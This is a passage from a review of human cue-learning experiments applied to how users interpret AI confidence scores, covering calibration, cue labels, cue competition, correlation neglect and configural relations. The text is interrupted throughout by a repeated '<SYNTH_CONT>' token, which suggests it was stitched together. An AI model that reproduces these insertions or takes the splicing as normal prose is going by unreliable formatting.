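| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65% | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 68% | 67% | 68% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67% | 74% | 70% | 69% |

Accuracy rises with confidence for DeepSeek and Claude, though both are still overconfident above 90%. For GPT-5.2 and Qwen, accuracy barely changes above 70%. Only Kimi's accuracy falls, by about 5 percentage points, and chance could easily explain that. Kimi gave 300 answers in total, so the margin of error on its accuracy above 90% is at least about 5 points. Answers above 90% also count in every column, so the figures understate any sharp drop at the top.

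On this evidence, curves where accuracy falls as confidence rises seem to be rare, so people's difficulty with relations that change direction matters less for AI confidence than the laboratory results alone would suggest. Flat stretches, where accuracy stays the same as confidence rises, look like the more common problem. Users expect accuracy to rise with confidence, which helps them when a score is overconfident but accuracy still rises with it. On a flat stretch, the same expectation leads them to see a difference in accuracy that doesn't exist.

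Developers can also remove a falling stretch before users see it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends isotonic regression for reliability diagrams that change direction. This method replaces the original scores with new ones that never fall as the original score rises. For the falling system in the table of invented systems, it would merge the top three levels and display 70% for all of them. The new scores would be calibrated, so users could take them literally, but they would no longer distinguish answers that are right 80% of the time from those that are right 60% of the time. The method also typically needs more than 1,000 cases with known outcomes.

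## Experiments on cue labels and prior beliefs

Users probably expect accuracy to rise with an AI's confidence partly because of the word "confidence". Cue-learning experiments have tested how much such labels help or hinder learning.

Experimenters measure the effect of labels by changing the names of the variables while keeping the numbers the same. One group might predict a "criterion" from "Cue 1" and "Cue 2", while another predicts a loan applicant's credit score from average monthly debt and number of creditors. A label is congruent if it suggests the actual relation between the numbers, and incongruent if it suggests a different one. For example, "monthly debt" is congruent when high values go with low credit scores, and incongruent when they go with high scores.

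### Meaningful names against "Cue 1"

Muchinsky and Dudycha ran this loan experiment with 160 undergraduates in 1975. The best linear prediction correlated 0.52 with the criterion in one version and 0.92 in the other. According to Holzworth's summary, participants given the meaningful cue names had higher achievement and better matching (G) in both versions, and were more consistent in the 0.52 version.

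The labels also affected how well people learned positive and negative relations. With "Cue 1" and "Cue 2", people did better when the validities were positive, in line with the general preference for positive relations. With the loan labels, they did about equally well with positive and negative validities, probably because debt suggests a negative relation, which offset the general preference.

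In a related 1974 experiment with 200 undergraduates, Muchinsky and Dudycha included a suppressor, a cue that improves predictions mainly by correcting for the error in another cue. The students used it only when the cues had meaningful names and the task was the noisier version. But they had trouble developing a consistent strategy when the names made no sense given the data.

Meaningful labels can even replace training. In 1981 Hendrix and Dudycha gave 150 people 200 trials, varying how much information and feedback they received. Those with meaningful labels could perform very well without feedback or information about the cues' validities. People without statistical training gained nothing from being told the validities, so meaningful labels were more useful to them.

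Labels don't always help people weight cues correctly, however. In 1980, Koele gave 60 students a task with nonlinear relations and found that meaningful labels made their judgments more consistent but didn't bring their weights any closer to the correct ones. Yet when questioned afterwards, the students who had seen the labels knew more about the task. They may have been unable to apply what they knew, or the questions may have prompted them to work it out.

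### Direction

People can use a cue's label to infer the direction of a relation, its strength, or both. They can also treat the label as a reason to disregard outcomes that don't fit. These affect learning differently, and Sniezek tested direction and strength in separate experiments in 1986.

In the experiment on direction, 89 undergraduates learned to predict a criterion from one cue. Their labels were either abstract, congruent (suggesting the correct direction), incongruent (suggesting the wrong direction), or neutral (meaningful but implying no particular relation). Students with congruent labels learned the relation best. Surprisingly, those with incongruent or neutral labels also learned it better than those with abstract ones. Warg and Brehmer seem to have found something similar, judging by the title of their 1982 report, "Both congruent and incongruent task contents facilitate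 learning of probabilistic inference tasks".

Sniezek's explanation is that meaningful names are easier to remember, reduce the number of rules people consider, and can be reinterpreted. Someone who sees that people with high debt tend to have good credit might decide that banks lend most to the people they trust. The name then supports the true relation almost as well as if it had suggested that relation from the start.

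A wrong direction is also easy to detect. In standard units, someone who predicts from a cue with a validity of 0.70 and has the direction right can reduce their mean squared error to 0.51. If they use the same multiplier with the wrong sign, the error is 2.47, nearly five times as large.

People can immediately use information about the direction of a cue's relation to the criterion. In 1978, Sniezek, Dudycha and Schmitt gave 60 students a task with two cues that were both negatively related to the criterion, a type of task that students had failed to learn in earlier work. Detailed instructions about the relations greatly improved achievement.

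More recent evidence suggests that an incongruent cue does slow learning. *The True Nature of the Congruence-Incongruence Effect and Varying Learning Trajectories* (Scholten, 2024) describes two experiments, with 258 people in total, based on the weather prediction task. Participants saw faces that looked more or less trustworthy, instead of cards with shapes, and predicted "truth" or "lie". Trustworthy-looking faces went with "truth" for the congruent group and with "lie" for the incongruent group. The incongruent group was less accurate, and rolling regression showed that its members were slower to settle on a good strategy.

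This is consistent with Sniezek's result, because her incongruent group also learned less than her congruent group. Only the comparison with abstract names showed that a wrong label could be better than none. Scholten compared the two groups of faces only with each other, so the difference could come from an advantage for one group, a disadvantage for the other, or both.

Scholten's second experiment added a gambling scenario, with "win" and "loss" as the outcomes, to test whether the effect depends on social judgment or just on pairing good with good and bad with bad. The second possibility would have wider consequences for AI scores. If people expect good things to go together, a high number in green next to an answer might lead them to strongly expect the answer to be right, even without the word "confidence".

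### Strength

In Sniezek's experiment on strength, 60 undergraduates learned two cues whose names, unless abstract, suggested which was more valid. Again, people with congruent labels knew most about the task. Those with incongruent labels were more consistent than those with abstract names but didn't know more. This combination is worrying for an AI score, because a user could consistently give the score the wrong weight and seem to have mastered the system.

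Beliefs about a cue's strength can also come from experience. In 1973 Dudycha, Dumoff and Dudycha had 180 undergraduates learn to use one cue whose validity changed partway through, either from 0.895 to 0.634 or the reverse. Before the change, people's responses matched the cue's validity. Afterward, those who had started with the strong cue responded to it much too strongly, and those who had started with the weak cue responded too weakly. Neither the amount of information about the change nor the number of trials before it had any systematic effect.

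This may be because misjudging a cue's strength adds much less error than getting its direction wrong. In the earlier example, where the cue had a validity of 0.45, doubling the proper multiplier raised the error by only a quarter. Users will therefore tend to notice quickly if high AI confidence goes with wrong answers, but may take a long time to notice that it is a weaker sign of accuracy than they thought.

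### Reasons to disregard the evidence

In the largest of the early labelling studies, cue names interfered with people's use of information they already had. In 1971 Miller asked 444 statisticians, clinicians and first-year students to predict 90 students' exam results from three cues. Miller told everyone the cues' correlations with the results, which were 0.48, −0.32 and 0.18, so they did not have to learn the direction or strength of any cue. Most groups saw either no names or false ones.

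Except for the statisticians, people did worse when the names conflicted with the correlations. The real names could mislead too, because the negatively correlated cue was the result of an essay written during the year, and most people would expect good essays to go with good exam results.

In experiments reported in 1977 and 1981, Adelman tested whether better feedback could overcome a misleading label. Some people saw only outcomes, and others received information about the task's properties. When the cues had meaningless names, the second group achieved more. With congruent names, outcomes alone worked just as well. With incongruent names, both groups did equally badly at first, and the extra information helped only after Adelman took steps to keep people motivated. Follow-up experiments with ten students suggested that the number of trials and the credibility of the feedback also mattered.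 A more detailed correction may achieve little if people distrust it because it conflicts with a familiar name.

People can keep a false belief because the outcomes never test it. In 1982, Björkman and Nilsson told 48 people, in effect, that a cue was informative, but made the outcome depend on each person's own prediction. They reduced their errors only if they could do so while still following the cue. Camerer found in 1981 that people became overconfident when outcomes depended on their judgments, and used relations that the labels suggested but the data didn't support. Similarly, a bank that rejects every applicant marked "will default, 90%" never sees which of them would have repaid.

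Labels that tell people a cue's direction or strength therefore speed learning when the label is right. People correct a wrong belief about direction more easily than one about strength, and a reason to disregard outcomes can only slow correction.

A confidence score gives the user a reason to discount errors. If the AI displays 90% and is wrong, the user can say that this was one of the expected 10% of errors. A single error is weak evidence against the score, but the evidence adds up quickly. Suppose a user is 95% sure that answers marked 90% are right 90% of the time, and thinks the only alternative is that they are right 60% of the time. If four of the next ten such answers are wrong, Bayes' rule lowers the user's certainty from 95% to 46%.

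It isn't clear that people use this excuse as much as they could. In 1980 Brehmer and Kuylenstierna gave people tasks whose content suggested uncertain relations, and people approached these tasks in the same way as abstract ones. In a 1986 study with 268 undergraduates, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen provided a rule that gave the right answer 70% of the time. Some students learned that 70% was about as well as anyone could do, yet they did as badly as students urged to beat the rule. Both groups changed strategies after errors more often than students who were warned against abandoning the rule. Offering money made performance worse, and so did having expertise or believing one had it.

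So showing users a 90% confidence score isn't enough to prevent two opposite mistakes. One user may explain away errors that show the score is too high, while another may stop trusting an accurate score after the first few errors.

### What "confidence: 90%" adds

"Monthly debt" suggests only a direction, whereas "confidence: 90%" gives the user a complete hypothesis to check against outcomes.

We can represent a prior belief simply as a number of imagined cases. Suppose a user who sees "confidence: 90%" begins as if they had seen 20 such answers, 18 right and 2 wrong. Another user sees the same answers marked "level D" and begins as if they had seen one right and one wrong. Each then adds the real outcomes to these imagined cases and uses the overall share of right answers as their estimate. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of these estimates in percentage points.

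| True accuracy | Label | At the start | After 10 cases | After 50 cases | After 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | "90%" | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | "level D" | 40 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 80% | "90%" | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 80% | "level D" | 30 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 60% | "90%" | 30 | 21 | 10 | 4 |
| 60% | "level D" | 10 | 13 | 7 | 3 |

When the stated accuracy is right, the percentage saves the user about 50 cases of learning. It still helps if the true figure is 80%, so a score doesn't have to be perfectly calibrated to be a useful label. If the true figure is 60%, the percentage does harm throughout, and after 50 cases the user who saw it still expects about 69% on average.

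The harm lasts longer the more firmly the user believes the number. If that belief carries the weight of 200 imagined cases instead of 20, the user still expects 84% after 50 real cases. By contrast, an error-correction rule with a fixed learning rate of 0.18, applied to plain percentages, removes 86% of any starting error within ten cases, so under that rule no label could do lasting harm. The experiment by Dudycha and colleagues fits the slower, imagined-cases version better, although its participants' beliefs came from experience instead of a label.

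Gonzalez's 1984 experiment also suggests that prior information can keep influencing people despite contrary evidence. On each of 160 trials, 160 undergraduates saw one of eight cues and predicted one of two outcomes. Each cue always led to the same outcome, so anyone who remembered the pairings could answer correctly. Misleading information given beforehand still noticeably affected their judgments. AI scores are much noisier, which should make a false starting belief harder to correct.

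### What people believe about AI before they see outcomes

People's expectations of an AI depend on the task as well as on the number it displays. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave people identical advice and told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human. The advice was actually the average answer of about 50 people. Everyone was told the source was 80% accurate, and nobody received feedback on individual questions. The main experiments had 436 participants and four tasks.

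| Task | Who people thought would do better | Accuracy gain, "human" advice | Accuracy gain, "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating paintings | AI (67%) | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |
| Identifying cities | AI (62%) | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Judging income from census data | AI (66%) | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Spotting sarcasm | Human (80%) | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |

Participants changed their answers more often in response to the source that most people thought was better at the task. This was the AI for paintings, cities and income, and the human for sarcasm. As in Miller's experiment, the name mattered even though everyone had the same number.

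The belief seemed to affect whether people used the advice at all, not how much they used it. Among those who changed their answers, Vodrahalli and colleagues found little difference between "human" and "AI" advice, and they saw a similar pattern with dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a lesion. So the average weight on AI advice may be low mostly because some people ignore it.

These starting beliefs may be out of date, because people have had far more experience with AI since 2022. But the link between beliefs and weights also appears in the 2026 study of age estimates from photographs, where people who thought the AI was more accurate gave it slightly more weight. The starting values that Li and Steyvers fitted imply that people take a displayed score of 90% almost literally but expect the AI to be right more than half the time when the score is 50%.

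### Confidence, probability or risk

An AI system's developer could describe the same loan prediction as "will repay, confidence 90%", "probability of repayment 90%" or "risk of default 10%". None of the labelling experiments above compared these wordings, but their results suggest that the choice of wording could make some difference.

A "risk" score reverses the direction, because a higher number means repayment is less likely. Muchinsky and Dudycha's loan experiment suggests this should cause little trouble if the name makes the direction obvious. A bare "score: 10" would be harder to learn, because users would probably assume that higher is better. A screen that shows confidence for one prediction and risk for another could also cause mistakes, since 90% would be reassuring as a confidence score but alarming as a risk score.

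The label "confidence" has a different problem, because the user has to combine it with the recommendation. "Probability of repayment" already combines the two, and it names an outcome the bank can count. "Confidence" could mean how often the AI is right or only how strongly it favours an answer, and a user who reads it the second way may not see a run of errors as evidence against it.

Small changes in wording can affect judgments even when the words don't describe the cue. In Gonzalez's experiment, calling the participant's own response a "guess" or a "hit" had such an effect. In 1990 Ruble and Cosier found that different sets of meaningful cue names changed the accuracy of 162 business students' predictions. An experimenter could test whether "confidence", "probability" and "risk" have such effects by showing three groups the same predictions, with a different one of these words for each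 group. Half of each group would see a calibrated system and the other half an overconfident one. The groups' first few judgments would show what each wording leads people to expect, and their later judgments would show how quickly they correct those expectations.

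## Experiments on competition between cues

How much people learn about an AI score depends on its label and on the other cues they see. People often give a cue less weight when another cue is more valid or more noticeable, which psychologists call cue competition. This competition is called overshadowing when people learn about the cues together, and blocking when they could already predict the outcome from one cue before the other appeared.

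### A two-stage example

Suppose a technician inspects machines. In the first stage, every machine that vibrates soon breaks down, and the technician learns to predict breakdowns from vibration. In the second stage, an AI system also shows an alert on every machine that vibrates. The table gives the weights that the error-correction rule eventually produces, where a total weight of 1 means the technician fully expects a breakdown.

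| Training | Weight on vibration | Weight on alert |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration only | 1.00 | – |
| Both from the start, equally noticeable | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both from the start, alert three times as noticeable | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Vibration first, then both | 1.00 | 0.00 |

When both cues are present from the start, they share one prediction error, and learning stops once their weights add up to 1. Each cue gets less weight than it would alone, which is called overshadowing. The more noticeable alert ends up with more weight because the original rule, as Gluck and Bower explain, gives each cue its own learning rate to reflect its salience, or how noticeable it is. The last row shows blocking, as in Kamin's experiment with the light and the tone, because the vibration already predicts every breakdown.

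Ignoring the alert does no harm here because the alert only repeats what the vibration shows. An AI score usually adds some information, so the rule predicts that blocking will wear off. Suppose a user's own impression has a validity of 0.60, the score has a validity of 0.70, and the two correlate 0.50. The best weight on the score is then 0.53. With a learning rate of 0.05, a complete beginner would give the score an average weight of 0.38 after 20 cases, while someone who had already learned to rely on their own impression would give it 0.26. After 100 cases, the weights would be 0.53 and 0.50. Blocking lasts longer when the cues are more strongly correlated, because only cases where they disagree can shift weight from one to the other.

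People show similar effects. Gluck and Bower cite a 1968 study by Trabasso and Bower in which people tended not to learn about a redundant cue once other cues were enough to give the right answer.

Gluck and Bower's experiment with invented patients tested whether people judge a symptom by how well it predicts a disease compared with the other symptoms present. A quarter of the patients had a rare disease and the rest had a common one. Half of the patients with one particular symptom had the rare disease, but the 19 students estimated 67% on average. The error-correction rule predicts an overestimate because patients with the common disease usually had other symptoms too, and the rule gives those symptoms most of the weight in predicting that disease.

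The students may instead have answered as if the question were about patients who had that symptom and no other. Of those patients, 67% had the rare disease, so on this reading the students' estimate was accurate. In support of this explanation, their diagnoses late in training closely followed the true proportions for each combination of symptoms.

### Competition between independent cues

In the technician example the cues always appeared together, so no amount of data could separate their effects. *Cue Competition Effects* (Busemeyer, Myung and McDaniel, 1993) found competition even between statistically independent cues. Participants predicted a criterion from cues linearly related to it. Raising the validity of one cue made them rely less on another, although the best weight for the other hadn't changed.

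The simple error-correction rule can't produce this after full training. In standard units, the average change in the weight of cue i is

α × (vᵢ − Σ wⱼrᵢⱼ)

where vᵢ is the validity of the cue and rᵢⱼ is its correlation with cue j. When the cues are independent, every rᵢⱼ is zero except the cue's correlation with itself, which is 1. That leaves α × (vᵢ − wᵢ), so the weight moves towards the cue's own validity and stops there. A cue with a validity of 0.40 ends up with a weight of 0.40 whether its companion has a validity of 0 or 0.80. In a companion paper, *Cue Competition Effects*, the same three researchers prove that many other adaptive networks have this limitation.

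Researchers also disagree about whether the rule explains competition in categorization tasks. Shanks argued in 1991 that it does. Melz, Cheng and colleagues disputed this in *Cue competition in human categorization* by calculating the weights that the rule produces after full training.

Kruschke and Johansen studied competition in a yes/no task. They kept one cue's validity fixed and presented that cue alone or with a second cue that was worthless, equally valid or more valid. People gave the fixed cue less weight as the second cue's validity rose. Kruschke and Johansen attribute this to limited attention, which shifts towards the more valid cue in their model, RASHNL.

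In a yes/no task, though, such a fall isn't necessarily a mistake. The table shows two ways of using a cue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. It uses the scale from the salience experiments described earlier, where this cue has a validity of 0.20 and the highest possible weight is 0.50.

| Second cue | Weight if responses copy the outcome rates | Weight if the person always picks the likelier outcome |
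|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Worthless | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Equally valid | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| More valid | 0.20 | 0 |

People on average don't seem to respond by always picking the likelier outcome, although that strategy gets the most answers right and produces a fall in weights much like the one Kruschke and Johansen found. When Edgell and colleagues gave people a single cue with a validity of 0.25, the average weight was about 0.24, which is what copying the outcome rates would give.

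Other experiments by the same researchers suggest how much competition can reduce the use of a cue. In two of them, people saw two relevant cues, each with a validity of 0.20, and one worthless cue. After more than 300 trials, the average weight on a relevant cue was about 0.12 in one experiment and 0.07 in the other. These weights were 37% to 60% of the cues' validity, whereas people who saw a single cue used it at nearly its full validity. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed in length and in the validity of the cues.

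### Noticeable cues

Kruschke and Johansen also varied how noticeable a cue was. This mattered little when people saw the cue alone, but a lot when an irrelevant second cue appeared beside it. A test that shows users an AI score on an otherwise empty screen may therefore be a poor guide to how much weight they will give the score in real software.

Edgell and colleagues found a similar problem with cues that had seemed equally noticeable. In earlier work, people had given a figure's colour, shape and size the same weight when only one of them was relevant. When two were relevant and equally valid, people gave them different weights. When the relevant cues were shape and size, for example, shape had an average weight of 0.132 and size only 0.058. The difference was still there in the last 80 of 400 trials.

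It is less certain that a noticeable but worthless cue reduces people's use of a valid one. In a 1996 study, Edgell, Castellan and others compared noticeable and inconspicuous worthless cues and found no reliable difference in how much people used the valid cue. Kruschke and Johansen later found a difference using pairs of words as cues, and argued that the 1996 study had too little data to detect it. Edgell and colleagues replied that people may not have realised the words formed pairs, which would make the later result hard to interpret.

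If Kruschke and Johansen are right, decoration could interfere with learning about an AI's confidence score. For example, a green badge that appears beside some answers for reasons unrelated to their accuracy might draw users' attention away from the score, even after they have seen hundreds of outcomes.

### When a second cue lowers performance

Competition between cues matters more because an extra cue can do harm, as it sometimes did in Dudycha and Naylor's 1966 experiment. Ten people learned each of six pairs of independent cues. One cue in each pair had a validity of 0.40 or 0.80, and the other had a validity of 0.20, 0.40 or 0.60. According to Holzworth's summary, adding a second cue to the weaker cue always helped, while adding one to the stronger cue always hurt.

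The harm from adding a weak cue is easy to explain. Someone who perfectly follows a cue with a validity of 0.80 achieves 0.80, and adding a second cue with a validity of 0.20 raises the best possible achievement only to 0.82. To benefit from the second cue, a person would need to weight both cues correctly and keep their consistency (Rs) above 0.97. Most people would lose more by becoming less consistent than they could gain from the second cue.

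This doesn't explain why a second cue of 0.60 would hurt, since the two cues together predict the criterion perfectly. Participants' consistency also stayed close to the predictability of the task, so they should have done very well with this pair. Perhaps people did worse than the two cues allowed, but not worse than they would have done with the strong cue alone.

The result suggests that the same AI score could help a novice and hinder an expert. The novice's own cues are weak, so even a moderately valid score adds a lot. An expert who already predicts well has less to gain and could become less consistent by trying to use the score.

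### Opposite predictions for AI users

Competition could reduce what users learn about the AI score or about their own cues. For example, if a trainee radiologist sees a prominent and fairly accurate score on every scan from the first day, the score could overshadow the features of the scan, so that the trainee learns less about them than someone trained without it. Supervisors might not notice the gap until the trainee has to read scans without the score, because the score makes up for the missing knowledge.

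A radiologist with 20 years of experience could have the opposite problem. The cues they already use in the scan could block learning about a new score, and they might keep ignoring it in cases where it could help.

Which of these happens should depend on the order of learning, the salience of each cue and their relative validity. Users are most likely to neglect their own cues when those cues are weak and they encounter the score first, in large type. Blocking is most likely when a skilled user gets an inconspicuous score that rarely differs from their own judgement. If an experienced user gets a prominent and highly accurate score, the order of learning favours their own cues, while salience and validity favour the score. The experiments described here don't show which the user would rely on more.

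No experiment appears to have tested overshadowing or blocking directly with AI scores. A suitable experiment would teach some people to predict from the case alone before adding the score, and show others both from the start. The score would be prominent for half of each group and small for the other half. Afterwards, everyone would judge some cases without the score and others from the score alone, which would show how much they had learned about each. A third group would train without the score to provide the baseline for overshadowing, and a fourth would train on the score alone to show how much people learn about it when nothing competes with it.

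Some research suggests that an AI score can affect one of the user's own cues, their confidence in their judgment. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examined whether people's self-confidence moves towards the confidence an AI displays. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), self-confidence did move this way, and the effect lasted after the AI was removed. Immediate feedback reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

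The experiment doesn't show overshadowing, because it didn't measure whether people had learned less about the task. The effect could still weaken a useful cue, though. Users can often tell when to overrule an AI by noticing that their own confidence is high and the AI's is low. If their confidence merely follows the AI's, the two cues become redundant and users lose that information.

### Redundant cues

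Cues are redundant when they carry some of the same information. In 1968 Naylor and Schenck gave nine groups of ten undergraduates 200 trials with two cues that correlated 0, 0.40 or 0.80 with each other. They also set predictability (Re) at 0.50, 0.70 or 0.90. People achieved more and were more consistent when the cues were more redundant, and the benefit to achievement was larger in the more predictable tasks.

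Redundancy may have helped because Naylor and Schenck held predictability constant. Overlapping cues usually contain less information, so each cue must become more valid as the overlap grows to keep predictability the same. If the two cues are equally valid and Re is 0.90, each has a validity of 0.64 when they are independent and 0.85 when they correlate 0.80. Someone who used only one cue would do much better in the second case.

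Schenck separated these effects in a 1969 dissertation. After 120 trials with independent cues, groups moved on to more redundant cues. Some groups had predictability held constant, while others had the cue validities held constant, so predictability dropped. People still became more consistent as redundancy rose, mainly in the more predictable tasks. In those tasks, the increase was larger than Schenck had expected if people kept the same cue weights.

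Switching between cues could produce an increase like this. Someone who relies on one of two cues at random on each trial has an Rs of 0.71 when the cues are independent, and 0.95 when they correlate 0.80. The switching is equally random in both cases, but the choice of cue matters less when the two mostly agree. Similarly, a bank might find that its staff became more consistent after it introduced an AI that used the same information as they did, even though their methods hadn't improved.

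More redundancy also doesn't lead to better predictions if the cues are no more valid. If two equally valid cues are uncorrelated and Re is 0.90, raising their correlation to 0.80 without changing their validities lowers Re to 0.67. People who were already fairly consistent could not make up for that loss by becoming more consistent.

People can also learn less about each cue when several redundant cues are present. In 1969 Eimas trained 270 children with two, three or four cues that all indicated the correct choice, and then tested the cues separately. Children trained with more cues learned less about each one.

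### Counting shared evidence twice

Even someone who knows how accurate an AI is can mistakenly treat redundant evidence as independent, an error economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) applies this concept to AI advice. In its model, the AI and the user each have some of the available evidence, and overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the user already has.

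One of their examples shows how much independence matters. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. After a single flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, it rises to 83.1%. But if the AI's flag only repeats the doctor's because both rely on the same shadow in an X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%, though a doctor who neglects the correlation would believe it is 83.1%.

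*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how much weight people should give AI evidence that overlaps with their own. The model adds the user's evidence and the AI's on the log-odds scale. If the evidence is independent, the best weight on each source is 1. If the two sources are equally strong and the user already knows half of the AI's evidence, the best weight on each falls to 0.67. A user who neglects correlation doesn't make this adjustment.

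Correlation neglect is therefore different from cue competition, and in some ways its opposite. In cue competition, users give an AI score less weight when an independent cue becomes more valid, even though the best weight stays the same. Users who neglect correlation don't lower the score's weight when it overlaps more with what they already know, even though they should. The two errors can partly cancel out, because a user who gives the score too little weight counts the shared evidence less than twice. Kong and colleagues point out that distrust can protect users in this way.

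Double counting can make AI assistance harmful, although the harm to yes/no decisions is often small. By Kong and colleagues' formulas, a person who is right 76% of the time alone would be right 75% of the time with an AI that is right 65% of the time and shares 90% of its evidence with them, if they gave the AI full weight. Counting the same evidence twice usually makes people more certain of the answer they already favoured, so most decisions don't change. The harm is larger when someone acts on the probability, as when a doctor orders surgery at 83% but would only order another test at 6.5%.

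Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions with one of two older language models, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. People recorded an answer and their confidence before seeing the AI's response. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people. Their accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with AI.

The people in Kong and colleagues' analysis gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight. The data ruled out the possibility that people completely ignored the correlation between the AI's evidence and their own, but Kong and colleagues couldn't estimate partial neglect precisely because there was little overlap to neglect. They estimated that people shared about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's. Overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. At these levels,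 double counting could have reduced accuracy only slightly. Underweighting the AI was the larger problem with GPT-4o, which was right 88% of the time alone but only 85% when paired with a person.

The low weight may reflect missing information rather than distrust of the AI. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right over as many as 50 attempts, but participants couldn't see those attempts. Someone who saw a single answer had no direct way of knowing whether the AI got that question right every time or only half the time. Displaying a well-calibrated score might have raised the weight by providing this information, but the study didn't test that.

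The older redundancy experiments also cannot show how common double counting is. Schenck's participants matched the best weights almost perfectly, but double counting does not lower matching (G) when two cues are equally valid. A person who counts their shared evidence twice overweights both cues in the same proportion, so G stays at 1. To detect the error with AI scores, researchers would have to record users' probability estimates and check whether the estimates are too extreme when the user and the AI have seen the same evidence.

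## Experiments on cues whose meaning depends on context

Competing or redundant cues can mislead people, but each cue means the same thing in every case, whereas the meaning of an AI score may change from case to case. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read X-rays. Most of the scans are of adults, and the developers had few scans of children to train it on.

| Displayed confidence | Adults (common) | Children (rare) |
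|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% right | 60% right |
| 90% | 95% right | 60% right |

This is a configural relation, in which the meaning of one cue depends on the value of another. For adults, an answer marked 90% is 35 percentage points more likely to be right than one marked 60%. For children, the two are equally likely to be right, so the score carries no information. If the AI were 10 points less accurate on children at every score, the relation wouldn't be configural, because a radiologist could learn separately what the score means and how much worse the AI does on children, then add the two effects.

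An ordinary calibration check can miss the problem. If six in seven scans at each score are of adults, the AI is right on 90% of the answers it marks 90% and on 60% of those it marks 60%, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. Yet a score of 90% is a little too low for adults and far too high for children.

A radiologist who learns a single meaning for the 90% score will learn its average accuracy, which depends on the mix of patients.

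| Share of adults | Average accuracy at "90%" | Error for adults | Error for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 2 points too low | 33 points too high |
| 86% (six in seven) | 90% | 5 points too low | 30 points too high |
| 60% | 81% | 14 points too low | 21 points too high |
| 20% | 67% | 28 points too low | 7 points too high |

When children are rarer, the average is closer to the AI's accuracy on adults and further from its accuracy on children. Suppose the radiologist alone would read 75% of the children's scans correctly, but defers to the AI whenever it shows 90%. With six adults to every child, deferring causes about 21 extra errors in every 1,000 answers marked 90%, all on children's scans. If the radiologist then moves to a clinic where only 20% of patients are adults, what they have learned about the 90% marking will be badly wrong, even though the AI hasn't changed.

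### Whether people learn configural relations

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl suggested that people might sometimes judge better than a mechanical formula because they can use configural relations. In *The Utilization of Configural Indicators in Decision Making*, Edgell, Harbison and colleagues report that the search for this ability in real experts had mixed success. Laboratory studies, in which people learn a new task from feedback, have been more productive.

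Edgell studied how much people use such relations. In a typical task, a patient has one of two strains of flu, and the participant sees the results of two tests. When test 2 has one value, test 1 points to the right strain 90% of the time. When test 2 has the other value, test 1 is right only half the time, which makes it useless. Taken alone, test 1 is right 70% of the time, and test 2 does not help predict the strain.

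Edgell's research from 1973 onwards, and work by others, showed that people can learn such relations but give configural information less weight than a single cue of the same validity. The weight falls further as the task becomes more complex. Edgell and Morrissey found in 1992 that people use configural information much more when the cues are parts of a single object, such as the colour and shape of one figure, than when they are separate items.

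### A third cue that shows which cue to believe

Edgell and Harbison's team suspected that people would find another kind of configural relation more natural, one in which a cue shows which of two other cues is worth using. For example, a symptom may lead a doctor to order a blood test instead of a scan. The team calls such a cue a configural indicator.

In the experiment, 181 students each diagnosed 400 invented patients and saw the correct answer after each diagnosis. The cues were the colour, shape and size of a figure. For one group, size was the indicator of which other cue to use. With one size, colour was right 90% of the time and shape was useless, and with the other size it was the reverse. In each of two control groups, size affected the validity of only one of these two cues, and the other was always useless.

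Edgell and colleagues report one weight for each cue and another for its combination with size. Adding or subtracting the two gives the cue's weight in each context, on the 0-to-0.50 scale used in the salience experiments. The table shows the results for the last 80 trials.

| | Weight when the cue was right 90% of the time | Weight when the cue was useless |
|---|---|---|
| If responses copied the outcome rates | 0.40 | 0 |
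| Size indicated which cue to use | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Size affected colour only | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Size affected shape only | 0.18 | 0.04 |

As predicted, students in the group where size was an indicator used it more. Their configural weight, half the difference between the two columns, was 0.11, compared with 0.04 and 0.07 in the control groups. The students whose size cue affected only colour relied on colour almost as much when it was useless as when it was very good.

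In the control groups, however, a student who followed colour every time would get 70% right, and no use of size could improve on that, because any answer had an even chance when colour was useless. In the indicator group, following the right cue at the right time raised the best possible score from 70% to 90%. Students may therefore have used the indicator more because it could raise their scores, rather than because the relation was more natural.

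The average weights in the indicator group imply that students got about 72% right, still far below 90% and hardly more than if they had followed one cue throughout. Some students may have mastered the rule while others never noticed it, which the average would not show.

A second experiment, with 407 students, gave similar results with colour, shape or size as the indicator. Configural weights were 0.10 to 0.15 with an indicator and 0.05 to 0.09 without one. Castellan and Edgell's 1973 model, in which people pick a cue or pattern to rely on for each trial, predicted weights of 0.12 and 0.09 without being fitted to the data. By contrast, RASHNL, which stores combinations of cues, predicted no difference when all three cues were equally noticeable.

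The third experiment, the most discouraging for AI scores, used the same rules with 96 students but replaced the figure with three written symptoms: a stuffy or runny nose, diarrhoea or constipation, and fever or chills. Configural weights fell to between 0.00 and 0.03, and having an indicator made no difference. By the same calculation as before, students in the indicator group got about 60% right, so they would have done better by following only one symptom.

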